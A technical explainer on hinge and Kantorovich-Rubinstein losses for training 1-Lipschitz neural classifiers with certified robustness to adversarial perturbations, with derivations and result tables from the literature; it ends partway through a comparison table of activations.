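# Hinge and Kantorovich-Rubinstein losses for training 1-Lipschitz classifiers

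## What a 1-Lipschitz classifier guarantees, and why its loss matters

A 1-Lipschitz classifier is a neural network for which the distance between two outputs is at most the distance between the two inputs. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Because a small change to the input can change the scores only slightly, the gap between the two highest scores gives a distance below which no change to the input can alter the prediction. The wider the gap, the larger this distance. The size of the gaps depends on the loss, the function that training minimises. Researchers have trained such networks with several losses, including the multiclass hinge loss, which penalises an example until its gap reaches a chosen size, and the hinge-KR loss, which adds a hinge term to an objective from optimal transport, the theory of moving mass as efficiently as possible.

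These guarantees matter because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Testing a network against known attacks can't guarantee that it will resist untried ones. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount how one defence after another looked sound until somebody tuned the attack better. Exact verification, which settles whether any perturbation of a given size changes a prediction, is NP-complete for ordinary networks with ReLU activations, so the computation required can grow extremely fast with network size. A 1-Lipschitz network gives its guarantee with one ordinary evaluation.

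### From a score gap to a distance

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖ for every pair of inputs x and z. It bounds the function's slope, and a 1-Lipschitz network has L ≤ 1. The bars denote Euclidean length unless another norm is named. For an image, the input is the list of its pixel values, usually between 0 and 1.

With two classes, labeled +1 and −1, the network needs only one score, f(x), and predicts its sign. Suppose f(x) is positive and a perturbation δ brings the score to zero or below. The score has then fallen by at least f(x). Because f is 1-Lipschitz, the score cannot fall by more than ‖δ‖, so ‖δ‖ must be at least f(x). The same argument applies to negative scores. Hence |f(x)| is a certified radius that can be computed from the score, and no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change the prediction.

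With more than two classes, the prediction margin is the true class's score minus the largest other score, and it is negative when the prediction is wrong. With a single score, the margin is the label times the score, y·f(x). The true class is unknown in deployment, so the certified radius uses the top score minus the runner-up, which equals the prediction margin whenever the prediction is right.

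If the vector of class scores F(x) is 1-Lipschitz, closing a gap of size M between the top class c and a rival j takes an input perturbation of length at least M/√2. The gap is the inner product of F(x) with a vector of length √2 that has +1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A perturbation δ moves F(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most √2‖δ‖. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use Hölder's inequality to prove the general version, in which inputs and outputs are both measured in the p-norm and the divisor is 2^(1−1/p). This divisor is √2 for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the maximum norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any one pixel value.

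In some networks, each score is 1-Lipschitz but the vector of scores need not be. This happens when the rows of the last layer have unit length but are not orthogonal. When the input moves by δ, one score can then fall by ‖δ‖ while its rival rises by ‖δ‖, so the gap between them can shrink by 2‖δ‖. This occurs, for example, when the two scores are g and −g, where g is a 1-Lipschitz function with slope 1. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) therefore certifies a radius of M/2 for these networks.

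| What is 1-Lipschitz | Norm | Certified radius | Gap needed for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single score f | Euclidean | \|f(x)\| | 0.1 (score size) |
| The whole score vector | Euclidean | M/√2 | 0.141 |
| Each score separately | Euclidean | M/2 | 0.2 |
| The whole score vector | Maximum | M/2 | 0.2 |

If the network has a known Lipschitz constant L other than 1, the radius must also be divided by L. Dividing by 2 where √2 would suffice makes the radius 29% smaller than necessary, though the guarantee still holds. Dividing by √2 when the scores are only separately 1-Lipschitz inflates every radius by 41% and makes the guarantee false.

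A certified radius guarantees that the prediction stays the same within that distance of x, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. At size zero this is ordinary accuracy, and at any larger size it is a lower bound on the share of examples that are both classified correctly and robust to perturbations up to that size.

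The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In the single-score case, suppose we walk straight from x to the nearest point of the boundary, where the score is zero. If the score falls at slope 1 all the way, its starting value equals the distance, and the certificate is exact. If the slope is below 1 anywhere along the walk, the starting value is smaller than the distance. The function with exact certificates everywhere is the signed distance function, whose value is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. According to Béthune and colleagues' analysis, among classifiers with the lowest possible error, the signed distance to the best boundary gives the largest certificates. A good 1-Lipschitz network should therefore reach slope 1, and people build these networks to meet that requirement.

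### Building a network that can reach slope 1

The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. The constant of a linear layer x ↦ Wx + b is the largest singular value of W, which is the most W can stretch any vector. ReLU, the usual activation, replaces negative values with zero and has constant 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value therefore makes a ReLU network 1-Lipschitz, though the rest of the design may also need to change.

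Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, showed why that falls short. The network's gradient at a point is a product of its layers' contributions, and a 1-Lipschitz layer can shrink the gradient but never enlarge it. The network therefore has slope 1 only if every layer preserves the gradient's length. ReLU does so only where its inputs are positive, and where they are all positive it leaves them unchanged. Anil and colleagues prove more generally that a network is linear if it has slope 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices have largest singular value at most 1, and its activations are monotone, 1-Lipschitz and act on one coordinate at a time.

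They replace the activation with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves length in both the forward and backward passes. It is nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input. The absolute value function shows how GroupSort differs from ReLU. A network can compute it by mapping a number x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting the pair in ascending order, and combining the result with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2. The output is exactly |x|, with slope 1, and both weight vectors have length 1. If ReLU replaces the sort and the final weights are both 1/√2, the output is |x|/2, which has half the slope and therefore gives half the certificate. The usual choice is groups of two, called MaxMin or GroupSort2.

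Anil and colleagues show that requiring all singular values of every weight matrix to equal 1, not just the largest, does not restrict what a network of slope 1 can compute. Such matrices are orthogonal, or have orthonormal rows or columns when they are not square. Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so the forward pass corrects it with an iteration due to Björck and Bowie. In its simplest form, one step replaces A with A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)). Each singular value s becomes s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four steps. Anil and colleagues found that about 15 steps usually give a close approximation, but that two or three per forward pass are enough during training, with 15 or more at the end to tighten the constraint. After training, the corrected matrices can be stored, and the network then takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network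 of the same size.

The standard example of a gradient norm preserving network is a 1-Lipschitz network with orthogonal weights and sorting activations. Convolutions need more elaborate constructions, and some of these guarantee the Lipschitz bound without exact orthogonality. The dot-product attention used in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

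The guarantee is valid only if the computed Lipschitz bound is not too small. Power iteration, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and radii that are too large. Brau and colleagues report that a formal verification effort found exploitable soundness errors in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known method for training certified networks.

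### Why a margin means little until the slope is fixed

Large margins don't show that an ordinary, unconstrained network is robust, because scaling its scores can make the margins as large as desired. Multiplying every score by 100 also multiplies every margin and the Lipschitz constant by 100, but leaves the decision boundary where it was.

Béthune and colleagues give a minimal example with two training inputs, −1 and 1, labeled −1 and 1, and a linear model, f(x) = Wx + b. If b = 0 and W is positive, the boundary is at 0, and each point is exactly 1 away from it, whatever the value of W. Binary cross-entropy, the most common classification loss, is log(1 + e^(−W)) for each point. It is 0.313 at W = 1 and about 0.00005 at W = 10. It keeps falling as W grows and never reaches zero, so there is no best W, but the classifier's robustness stays at 1. A hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches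 a chosen value m. Setting W = m achieves this for any m, so even a margin of 1,000 doesn't make the classifier more robust.

Under the constraint |W| ≤ 1, cross-entropy reaches its minimum, 0.313, at W = 1 and b = 0. The score is then f(x) = x, the signed distance to the boundary, and the certificate at each point is 1, the true distance. The margin m is now a length in input space, and a hinge loss can reach zero only if m is at most 1, half the distance between the two points.

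The same thing happens in networks of any depth. Suppose training drives the cross-entropy to zero on a dataset that contains both labels. The score at some positive example must then go to plus infinity and the score at some negative example to minus infinity, while the distance between the two examples stays fixed. The difference in scores divided by that distance is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the constant goes to infinity too. Béthune and colleagues prove this, and they also report an experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Over 25 epochs of training, the spectral norm of the network's weights grew fivefold while validation accuracy stayed near 99%. When the Lipschitz constant is large, even a large margin can vanish within a short distance. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard ResNet-56 network around one photograph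 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Bounding the slope also makes some losses usable that would otherwise have no minimum. The loss −y·f(x), for example, falls as the scores become larger in the right direction, and an unconstrained network can lower it indefinitely by scaling up its scores. For a 1-Lipschitz network on a bounded domain, the scores at any two inputs differ by at most the diameter of the domain, so if the loss weights the two classes equally, the total gain cannot exceed that diameter. With unequal weights, adding a constant to every score could still lower the loss without limit. The KR term in the hinge-KR loss, the mean score on one class minus the mean score on the other, is an objective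 of this kind and has a finite optimum only because of the constraint. Cross-entropy gains a minimum for a related reason. If any score exceeds the diameter in magnitude, all the scores share its sign, so one class is entirely misclassified, and the loss on that class grows without limit as the scores grow.

### The constraint limits the slope, not the boundary

A 1-Lipschitz classifier can draw boundaries as complicated as those of an ordinary network. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz and keeps the ranking of the classes at every input, so the boundary, accuracy and true robustness stay the same. Béthune and colleagues also prove that for any two-class classifier whose class regions are closed sets, there is a 1-Lipschitz function with slope 1 almost everywhere whose sign agrees with the classifier. They use the signed distance function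 to construct it. They also trained a network to fit the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, and the network followed the curve's sharp corners.

These results concern functions, and don't show whether the networks that people build can approximate them. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but their proof assumes a constraint based on the maximum norm. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that no such theorem exists for the orthogonal networks that people use in practice, though they had not found a function that these networks failed to approximate. The division argument also doesn't make a network robust. If the network's Lipschitz constant is huge, dividing by it leaves tiny scores, so the certificates cover only tiny perturbations.

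So the constraint does not determine the decision boundary, and the one a network learns depends on the loss. An experiment with random labels illustrates this. Béthune and colleagues randomised the labels of CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes, and trained the same small 1-Lipschitz network of three dense layers to memorise them with each loss. It fitted 99.9% of the training images with cross-entropy and 99.8% with the hinge-KR loss, but robust accuracy on those images at a radius of 36/255 was 38% with cross-entropy and 91% with hinge-KR. Because the labels were random, both networks were at chance on new images. The comparison used a single setting of each loss, so it does not establish which is better, and a different setting of the cross-entropy could well have narrowed the gap.

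How much the setting matters is plain from another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels. Cross-entropy has a temperature τ that multiplies the scores inside the loss. In an unconstrained network it hardly matters, since the weights can absorb it. In a 1-Lipschitz network they cannot, and raising τ has the same effect on the loss as loosening the slope limit. Béthune and colleagues trained one convolutional architecture at six temperatures:

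| Temperature τ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The highest temperature gives the best accuracy but almost no certificates at the largest radius. As the radius grows, the best temperature for certified accuracy drops from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5, although the last few differences are small and have no error bars. Most software sets the temperature τ to 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues partly blame that default for 1-Lipschitz networks' reputation for inaccuracy.

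Tuning the temperature works, but temperature is not a distance, so finding the right value for a given radius takes trial and error. With a margin loss, the margin can be set directly from the radius. If the whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz, an example counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε exactly when its prediction margin is at least √2·ε. A hinge loss with m = √2·ε is zero on those examples and positive on all others.

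## Training with the multiclass hinge loss

With more than two classes, a hinge loss can compare the true class with every wrong class or only with the closest one. Write t for the true class, y_i for the score of class i and m for the margin parameter. Anil and colleagues add up a penalty over all the wrong classes:

L_sum = Σ_{i≠t} max(0, m − (y_t − y_i))

Brau and colleagues give the form that uses only the highest-scoring wrong class:

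L_top = max(0, m − (y_t − max_{i≠t} y_i))

L_top and L_sum are both zero exactly when the prediction margin is at least m. Otherwise, L_top is m minus the prediction margin. L_sum is at least L_top and at most L_top times the number of wrong classes.

### What each form does to the scores

When the prediction margin is below m, the gradient of L_top with respect to the scores is −1 for the true class, +1 for the highest-scoring wrong class and 0 for the rest, so gradient descent raises the true class's score and lowers that wrong class's score. For L_sum, let k be the number of wrong classes whose scores lie above y_t − m. The gradient is −k for the true class and +1 for each of those k classes. The two losses therefore have the same gradient when k is 0 or 1 and different gradients when k is larger.

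Here are four examples with three classes, the first class true and m = 0.2:

| Scores | Prediction margin | L_top | Gradient of L_top | L_sum | Gradient of L_sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.65, 0.30) | 0.25 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.90, 0.75, 0.30) | 0.15 | 0.05 | (−1, +1, 0) | 0.05 | (−1, +1, 0) |
| (0.90, 0.75, 0.72) | 0.15 | 0.05 | (−1, +1, 0) | 0.07 | (−2, +1, +1) |
| (0.40, 0.75, 0.30) | −0.35 | 0.55 | (−1, +1, 0) | 0.65 | (−2, +1, +1) |

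The second and fourth rows have the same gradient under L_top, although one example almost meets the margin and the other is badly misclassified. The size of the shortfall affects the loss but not the gradient.

Under L_sum, an example with k wrong classes within the margin has a gradient of length √(k² + k), so examples close to many classes have more influence on training. In a ten-class problem, this length reaches 9.5 when all nine wrong classes are within the margin, compared with 1.4 under L_top. A gradient norm preserving network keeps the length almost unchanged back to the early layers, so the weight updates differ too. The difference between the losses also matters more as m grows. With m = 0.7071, the third class in the second row is also within the margin, and L_sum rises to 0.66 while L_top is 0.56.

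L_top matches the certified radius more closely, because the radius depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class. But lowering that class's score can leave another wrong class with the highest score, whereas L_sum acts on all the wrong classes at once. None of the experiments described below compares the two losses on the same network, so there is little basis for preferring either.

### Setting the margin from a target radius

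For a score vector that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, the margin that matches a target radius ε is m = √2·ε. The usual benchmark radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141, which gives m ≈ 0.200. Radii of 72/255 and 108/255 give margins of 0.399 and 0.599.

The scores in the second row of the table, (0.90, 0.75, 0.30), have a prediction margin of 0.15, so with m = 0.2 the loss is 0.05. The certified radius is 0.15/√2 = 0.106, which is below the target of 0.141. The shortfall is the loss divided by √2, or 0.035. The example is classified correctly but does not count towards certified accuracy at 36/255, and it still contributes to the gradient during training because its loss is not zero.

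If the network's Lipschitz constant is L rather than 1, the margin m becomes √2·L·ε. Normalising the images can change L, which is easy to overlook. Dividing every pixel value by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies distances by four, so a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the normalised pixels has constant 4 in the original ones, and a radius of ε = 36/255 then needs m ≈ 0.80.

Scaling the scores and the margin by the same factor does not change which network minimises the hinge loss. If the scores are K·G(x), where G is 1-Lipschitz, and the margin is K·a, every term in the loss has a factor of K, so the total is K times the loss of G with margin a. Cross-entropy lacks this property, so its temperature needs separate tuning.

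### The condition for the maximum norm

Anil and colleagues used the hinge loss to certify robustness to perturbations measured in the maximum norm. If the score vector has Lipschitz constant K in this norm, a perturbation of size ε can lower the true class's score by up to K·ε and raise another class's score by up to K·ε, so the guarantee requires a prediction margin above 2K·ε.

Anil and colleagues state the condition as a margin above K·ε/2, which is four times too small. For example, a network with one input x and two scores, x and −x, has K = 1 in the maximum norm. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.6, so the printed condition would guarantee the prediction for any perturbation smaller than 1.2. But a perturbation of −0.4 moves the input to −0.1, where the scores are −0.1 and 0.1 and the prediction changes. The corrected condition, a margin above 2K·ε, guarantees the prediction for perturbations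 smaller than 0.3, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

Their plot of guaranteed accuracy uses yet another threshold, K·ε. If they counted the examples with a prediction margin above K·ε, each point on the curve is valid only at half the perturbation size shown. The error rates they measured by attacking the networks don't depend on this threshold.

### Where the method came from

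Combining a margin with a limit on slope predates its use in deep networks. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) extended large-margin classification, the principle behind the support vector machine, to spaces where only distances between points are available. They looked for a function f with y·f(x) ≥ 1 at every training point and the smallest possible Lipschitz constant L. Dividing f by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function whose margins are at least 1/L, so minimizing L maximizes the smallest margin. The support vector machine and the nearest-neighbour classifier are both special cases of this approach.

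Training a 1-Lipschitz network with a hinge loss means fixing the slope limit and the margin beforehand, then minimising the total shortfall from that margin. Some examples may therefore miss the margin or be misclassified. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) had already trained deep networks for a margin proportional to an estimated upper bound on their Lipschitz constant. Anil and colleagues, whose networks have a Lipschitz constant known in advance, report that the hinge loss was more effective than that method, but they give no figures.

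Their own experiment used MNIST and fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. After each update, they projected the rows of the weight matrices so that the network kept a Lipschitz constant of K = 1,000 in the maximum norm. They trained with L_sum at m = 100 and m = 300, which they label 0.1 and 0.3 after the ratio m/K. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks and networks whose training included adversarial examples. The attack in the table is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps towards a misclassification while staying within the allowed distance.

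| Training | Activation | Error, no attack | Error, PGD at 0.1 | Error, PGD at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MaxMin | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Hinge, m/K = 0.1 | ReLU | 6.2% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Hinge, m/K = 0.1 | MaxMin | 1.9% | 44.4% | 99.8% |
| Hinge, m/K = 0.3 | ReLU | 16.9% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Hinge, m/K = 0.3 | MaxMin | 5.3% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
| Adversarial, size 0.1 | not stated | 1.0% | 17.9% | 100% |
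| Adversarial, size 0.15 | not stated | 1.4% | 15.1% | 99.7% |

Tripling the margin cut the MaxMin network's error under the smaller attack from 44.4% to 24.4% but raised its error on clean images from 1.9% to 5.3%. The activation mattered about as much as the margin. At the same margin, ReLU networks did far worse both on clean images and under the smaller attack, as one would expect from networks that cannot use all the slope the Lipschitz constraint allows.

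The labels 0.1 and 0.3 overstate the robustness the loss was set up to produce. Under the corrected condition, an example that just reaches the hinge margin has a certified radius of m/2K, which is 0.05 for the label 0.1 and 0.15 for the label 0.3. So it is not surprising that attacks of size 0.1 still often succeeded against the network labelled 0.1.

Adversarial training gave lower error at size 0.1 but failed almost completely at 0.3. The comparison at 0.3 is tentative because Anil and colleagues had trouble attacking the MaxMin network with the larger margin. They had to run 200 steps from a smaller random start, and a better attack might push its error above 77.7%. They also expected adversarial training to do better with a larger convolutional network. We can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the hinge loss, because the ordinary networks differ from the hinge-trained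 ones in both the loss and the slope constraint.

### Convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) extended the method to convolutional networks and Euclidean certificates. Their main contribution is BCOP, a way to build orthogonal convolutions from small orthogonal pieces. They trained every 1-Lipschitz convolutional network for 200 epochs with the hinge loss, using m = 2.12 on MNIST and m = 0.7071 on CIFAR-10, and repeated each run five times. The networks labelled "Small" and "Large" have two and four convolutional layers, respectively. The table also includes a fully connected network of the kind Anil and colleagues used, and a network that Wong and colleagues (2018) trained by directly optimising a lower bound on robustness.

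| Network | MNIST accuracy | MNIST certified at 1.58 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP, Small | 97.5% | 45.8% | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| BCOP, Large | 98.7% | 56.4% | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| Fully connected | 98.7% | 54.5% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Wong and colleagues, Large | 88.1% | 44.5% | 59.8% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the large BCOP network beat the bound-optimising method by 12 percentage points in accuracy and almost 8 in certified accuracy. Under a PGD attack of radius 36/255, the large network was 64.1% accurate, so its true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 58.3% and 64.1%. For the small network, the range is 50.0% to 51.3%. Certified accuracy is therefore not very far below true robust accuracy for these networks, at least at this radius.

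This experiment compares layers under the same hinge loss, so it shows how much the results depend on the network. With the Large architecture on CIFAR-10 and m = 0.7071, certified accuracy was 58.3% with BCOP, 53.6% when Li and colleagues instead divided each convolution by its largest singular value, and 43.4% with a looser bound on that value. It fell to 27.5% when they froze the BCOP convolutions at their random starting values and trained only the final dense layers. On MNIST, the frozen version had no certified examples at radius 1.58.

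The chosen margins are √2 × 1.5 for MNIST and √2 × 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which correspond to radii of 1.5 and 0.5. The MNIST radius is slightly below the evaluation radius of 1.58, and the CIFAR-10 radius is about three and a half times the evaluation radius of 0.141.

Why would anyone set the margin so far above what the radius requires? Part of the answer is that the hinge loss measures shortfalls and certified accuracy counts examples. With m = √2·ε exactly, an example that falls just short adds almost nothing to the loss but is still a complete failure in the count. A low average loss can then coexist with many failures. If m is larger than √2·ε, every example whose prediction margin is below √2·ε has a loss of at least m − √2·ε. The share of such examples is therefore at most

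average loss / (m − √2·ε).

With m = 0.7071 and ε = 36/255, the denominator is 0.507, so an average loss of 0.1 would mean that at most 20% of examples lack the certificate. A larger margin also leaves room for test images to score somewhat worse than training images. But 0.7071 isn't necessarily the best value, and tuning is needed to decide how much accuracy to give up for a larger margin.

In *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, Su, Byeon and Huang (2021) built orthogonal convolutions from paraunitary systems, which are filters that preserve signal length at every frequency. This allowed them to train much deeper networks. For each model, they tried margins of 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and kept the margin that gave the best robust accuracy. On a 22-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10, training and test accuracy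 rose with the margin, but robust accuracy fell once the margin passed 0.1.

The rise in ordinary accuracy is the opposite of what Anil and colleagues saw on MNIST. One possible explanation is that at a margin of 0.001 an example stops contributing to the loss as soon as the network barely classifies it correctly, and the next few updates can easily make it misclassified again. The fall in robust accuracy is harder to interpret because, for their residual networks, Su and colleagues report accuracy under PGD, not certified accuracy. These networks also take normalised images, which raises their Lipschitz bound. Even without the normalisation, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a certified radius of only 0.07, half of 36/255. The best margin against an attack may well be too small for the best certificates, so 0.1 is not a value to copy for certified training.

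For certified accuracy, Su and colleagues used the same Large architecture as Li and colleagues. With BCOP layers and their own settings, they reached 74.8% accuracy and 58.8% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with Li and colleagues' 72.2% and 58.3%. Su and colleagues report the best of five runs, while Li and colleagues report the average of five, so the certified figures are practically the same.

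### Examples past the margin

Once an example's prediction margin reaches m, its loss and gradient are both zero, so the hinge loss does nothing to enlarge its certificate further, even when the certificate could grow without a tradeoff.

For the earlier linear model f(x) = Wx + b with |W| ≤ 1 and training points −1 and 1, the loss with m = 1 is zero only at W = 1 and b = 0. The boundary is then in the middle and both certificates equal 1. With m = 0.5, many choices of W and b give zero loss. At W = 0.5 and b = 0, the boundary is still in the middle, but both certificates are only 0.5. At W = 1 and b = 0.5, the boundary moves to −0.5, and the point at −1 really is only 0.5 away from it. The loss is also zero at W = 1 and b = 0, so minimizing it does not favor this better classifier over the other two.

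The hinge loss does not encourage margins larger than m, but in practice they often occur because an update made for one example changes the scores of others. In Li and colleagues' MNIST result, 56.4% of the test images had a certificate of 1.58, which needs a prediction margin of 2.23, even though the hinge loss was already zero at 2.12.

A smoother loss keeps some gradient on such examples. Brau and colleagues describe one that goes back to Tsuzuku and colleagues and that Prach and Lampert later extended. It subtracts m from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature T, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by T. Written out, it is

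T·log(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp((m − (y_t − y_i))/T)),

which approaches L_top as T goes to zero. If only one rival matters, an example's gradient is 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/T)) times the full hinge gradient, where M is its prediction margin. For an example 0.1 past the margin, that factor is 12% at T = 0.05 and 45% at T = 0.5. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but cost more ordinary accuracy.

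A good argument for leaving these examples alone is that slope is limited and other examples may need it more. If two inputs from different classes are at distance d, the gap between their two class scores can change by at most √2·d from one input to the other, so their prediction margins can add up to at most √2·d. For both to have margin m, m can be at most d/√2, so the target radius can be at most d/2.

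Suppose that sum is limited to 0.4 and the target is m = 0.2. One network gives the two examples margins of 0.6 and −0.2, so it misclassifies the second example and has a hinge loss of 0.4. Another gives them 0.2 each, so both are at the target radius and the hinge loss is zero. A loss that only rewarded the total margin would treat the two networks as equal. Brau and colleagues describe losses in this setting as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget", and they point to a recent loss, logit annealing, that deliberately puts less weight on examples well past the target so that training can concentrate on the rest.

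This argument is convincing when the goal is certified accuracy at one radius and the examples compete. It is weaker when they don't compete, as in the two-point example with m = 0.5, where raising W from 0.5 to 1 doubles both certificates. It is also weaker when the goal is good certificates over a range of radii, or a large average radius, because the part of a certificate beyond ε then has value too.

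## Using the Wasserstein distance as a classification objective

The hinge loss on an example is zero once its margin reaches m. The KR term, the mean score on the positive class minus the mean score on the negative class, has no such cutoff, so raising the score of a positive example always increases it at the same rate. Its maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two classes, and the function that attains the maximum can serve as a classifier. This classifier has the best possible certificates by one plausible measure, but its accuracy is barely better than guessing on some easily separable problems.

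### The transport problem and its dual

Let P be the distribution of inputs in class +1 and Q the distribution in class −1. Think of P as a pile of earth that we must reshape into Q. A transport plan π lists how much mass travels from each point x to each point z. It must use up exactly the mass that P has at each x and deliver exactly the mass that Q needs at each z. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan:

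W₁(P, Q) = min over plans π of E_π ‖x − z‖

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the classes are, even when they do not overlap. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, illustrate this with two parallel line segments, one shifted sideways from the other by θ. The Wasserstein-1 distance between them is |θ|. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for every nonzero θ, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite but has the same value for every nonzero θ.

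Searching over all plans is impractical for images. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality replaces this with a search over functions:

W₁(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of E_P f(x) − E_Q f(z)

One half of this equation has a short proof. Take any 1-Lipschitz function f and any plan π. The plan's starting points follow P and its end points follow Q, so

E_P f(x) − E_Q f(z) = E_π [f(x) − f(z)] ≤ E_π ‖x − z‖.

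The value of any such function is therefore at most the cost of any plan. The harder part of the theorem is that the largest value equals the lowest cost.

If f and π are both optimal, the two sides are equal, so the difference ‖x − z‖ − (f(x) − f(z)) averages to zero over the plan. Since this difference is never negative, it must be zero for almost every pair that the plan matches, which means that f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖ for those pairs.

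This also fixes the slope. On the straight line from x to z, the score has to fall by the full length of the line, and it can't fall faster than 1 per unit of distance, so it falls at exactly that rate all the way. Where f is differentiable on this line, its gradient has a component of 1 along the line and a total length of at most 1. The gradient therefore has no component perpendicular to the line and is the unit vector pointing from z to x. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) gives this proof and concludes that the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere on both distributions, provided that f is differentiable there and no mass stays where it is.

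An example from Anil and colleagues shows why the condition about differentiability matters. All of P is at 0, and Q is split equally between −1 and 1. The best function is −|x|, and the distance is 1. The function has a slope of magnitude 1 along both routes, but it has no gradient at 0, where all of P sits. The result also doesn't determine the slope away from the routes, which can have any magnitude up to 1.

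### Estimating the distance with a network

Arjovsky and colleagues used the dual to train generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce samples that resemble real data. A second network, the critic, learns to maximise its mean score on real samples minus its mean score on generated ones. The generator then changes its samples to reduce that difference. By default the critic gets five updates for each generator update, because the critic's gradient becomes more reliable as the critic approaches its optimum.

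"Wasserstein GAN" limits the critic's slope by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. This makes the critic K-Lipschitz for some K that depends on the architecture, but the value of K is unknown. At best the critic estimates K·W₁. Not knowing K does little harm when training a generator, but computing a certified radius requires dividing by K.

Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Weights take a long time to reach a loose limit, while a tight one makes gradients vanish in deep networks. In a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and weights of at most 0.01 in magnitude, the largest singular value can be as high as 5.12, but only if every weight is at the limit and the matrix has rank one, so that all 512 outputs depend on the same weighted sum of the inputs. With random signs, weights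 at the limit give a largest singular value of only about 0.45. The clipping limit is therefore a poor guide to the slope, and a layer can reach the largest slope the limit allows only by discarding nearly all the information in its input.

Consistent with this, Gulrajani and colleagues found that when they trained 12-layer ReLU critics with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradient in each case either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipping also pushed the weights towards the two ends of the permitted range. On toy datasets, the clipped critics learned functions much simpler than the optimal ones.

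They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, which penalises the squared difference between the gradient's length and 1 at random points on lines between real and generated samples. This made generative networks much easier to train, but it only approximately controls the slope, and only at the sampled points. As *Point Cloud GAN* (2018) points out, the resulting function need not be Lipschitz with the intended constant, and the estimate need not be a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. A classifier trained this way would have no valid certificates.

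Building the constraint into the layers solves both problems. By weak duality, the KR value of a 1-Lipschitz network can't exceed the true distance between the distributions its inputs are drawn from, so the higher of two such networks' estimates is closer to the true distance. Anil and colleagues used this to compare activations on a problem with a known answer. They put all of P at the origin and spread Q evenly over a sphere of radius 1, so the distance is exactly 1 and the best function is a cone. The table gives their estimates for MaxMin (GroupSort with groups of two), FullSort (sorting a whole layer at once), and ReLU.

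| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
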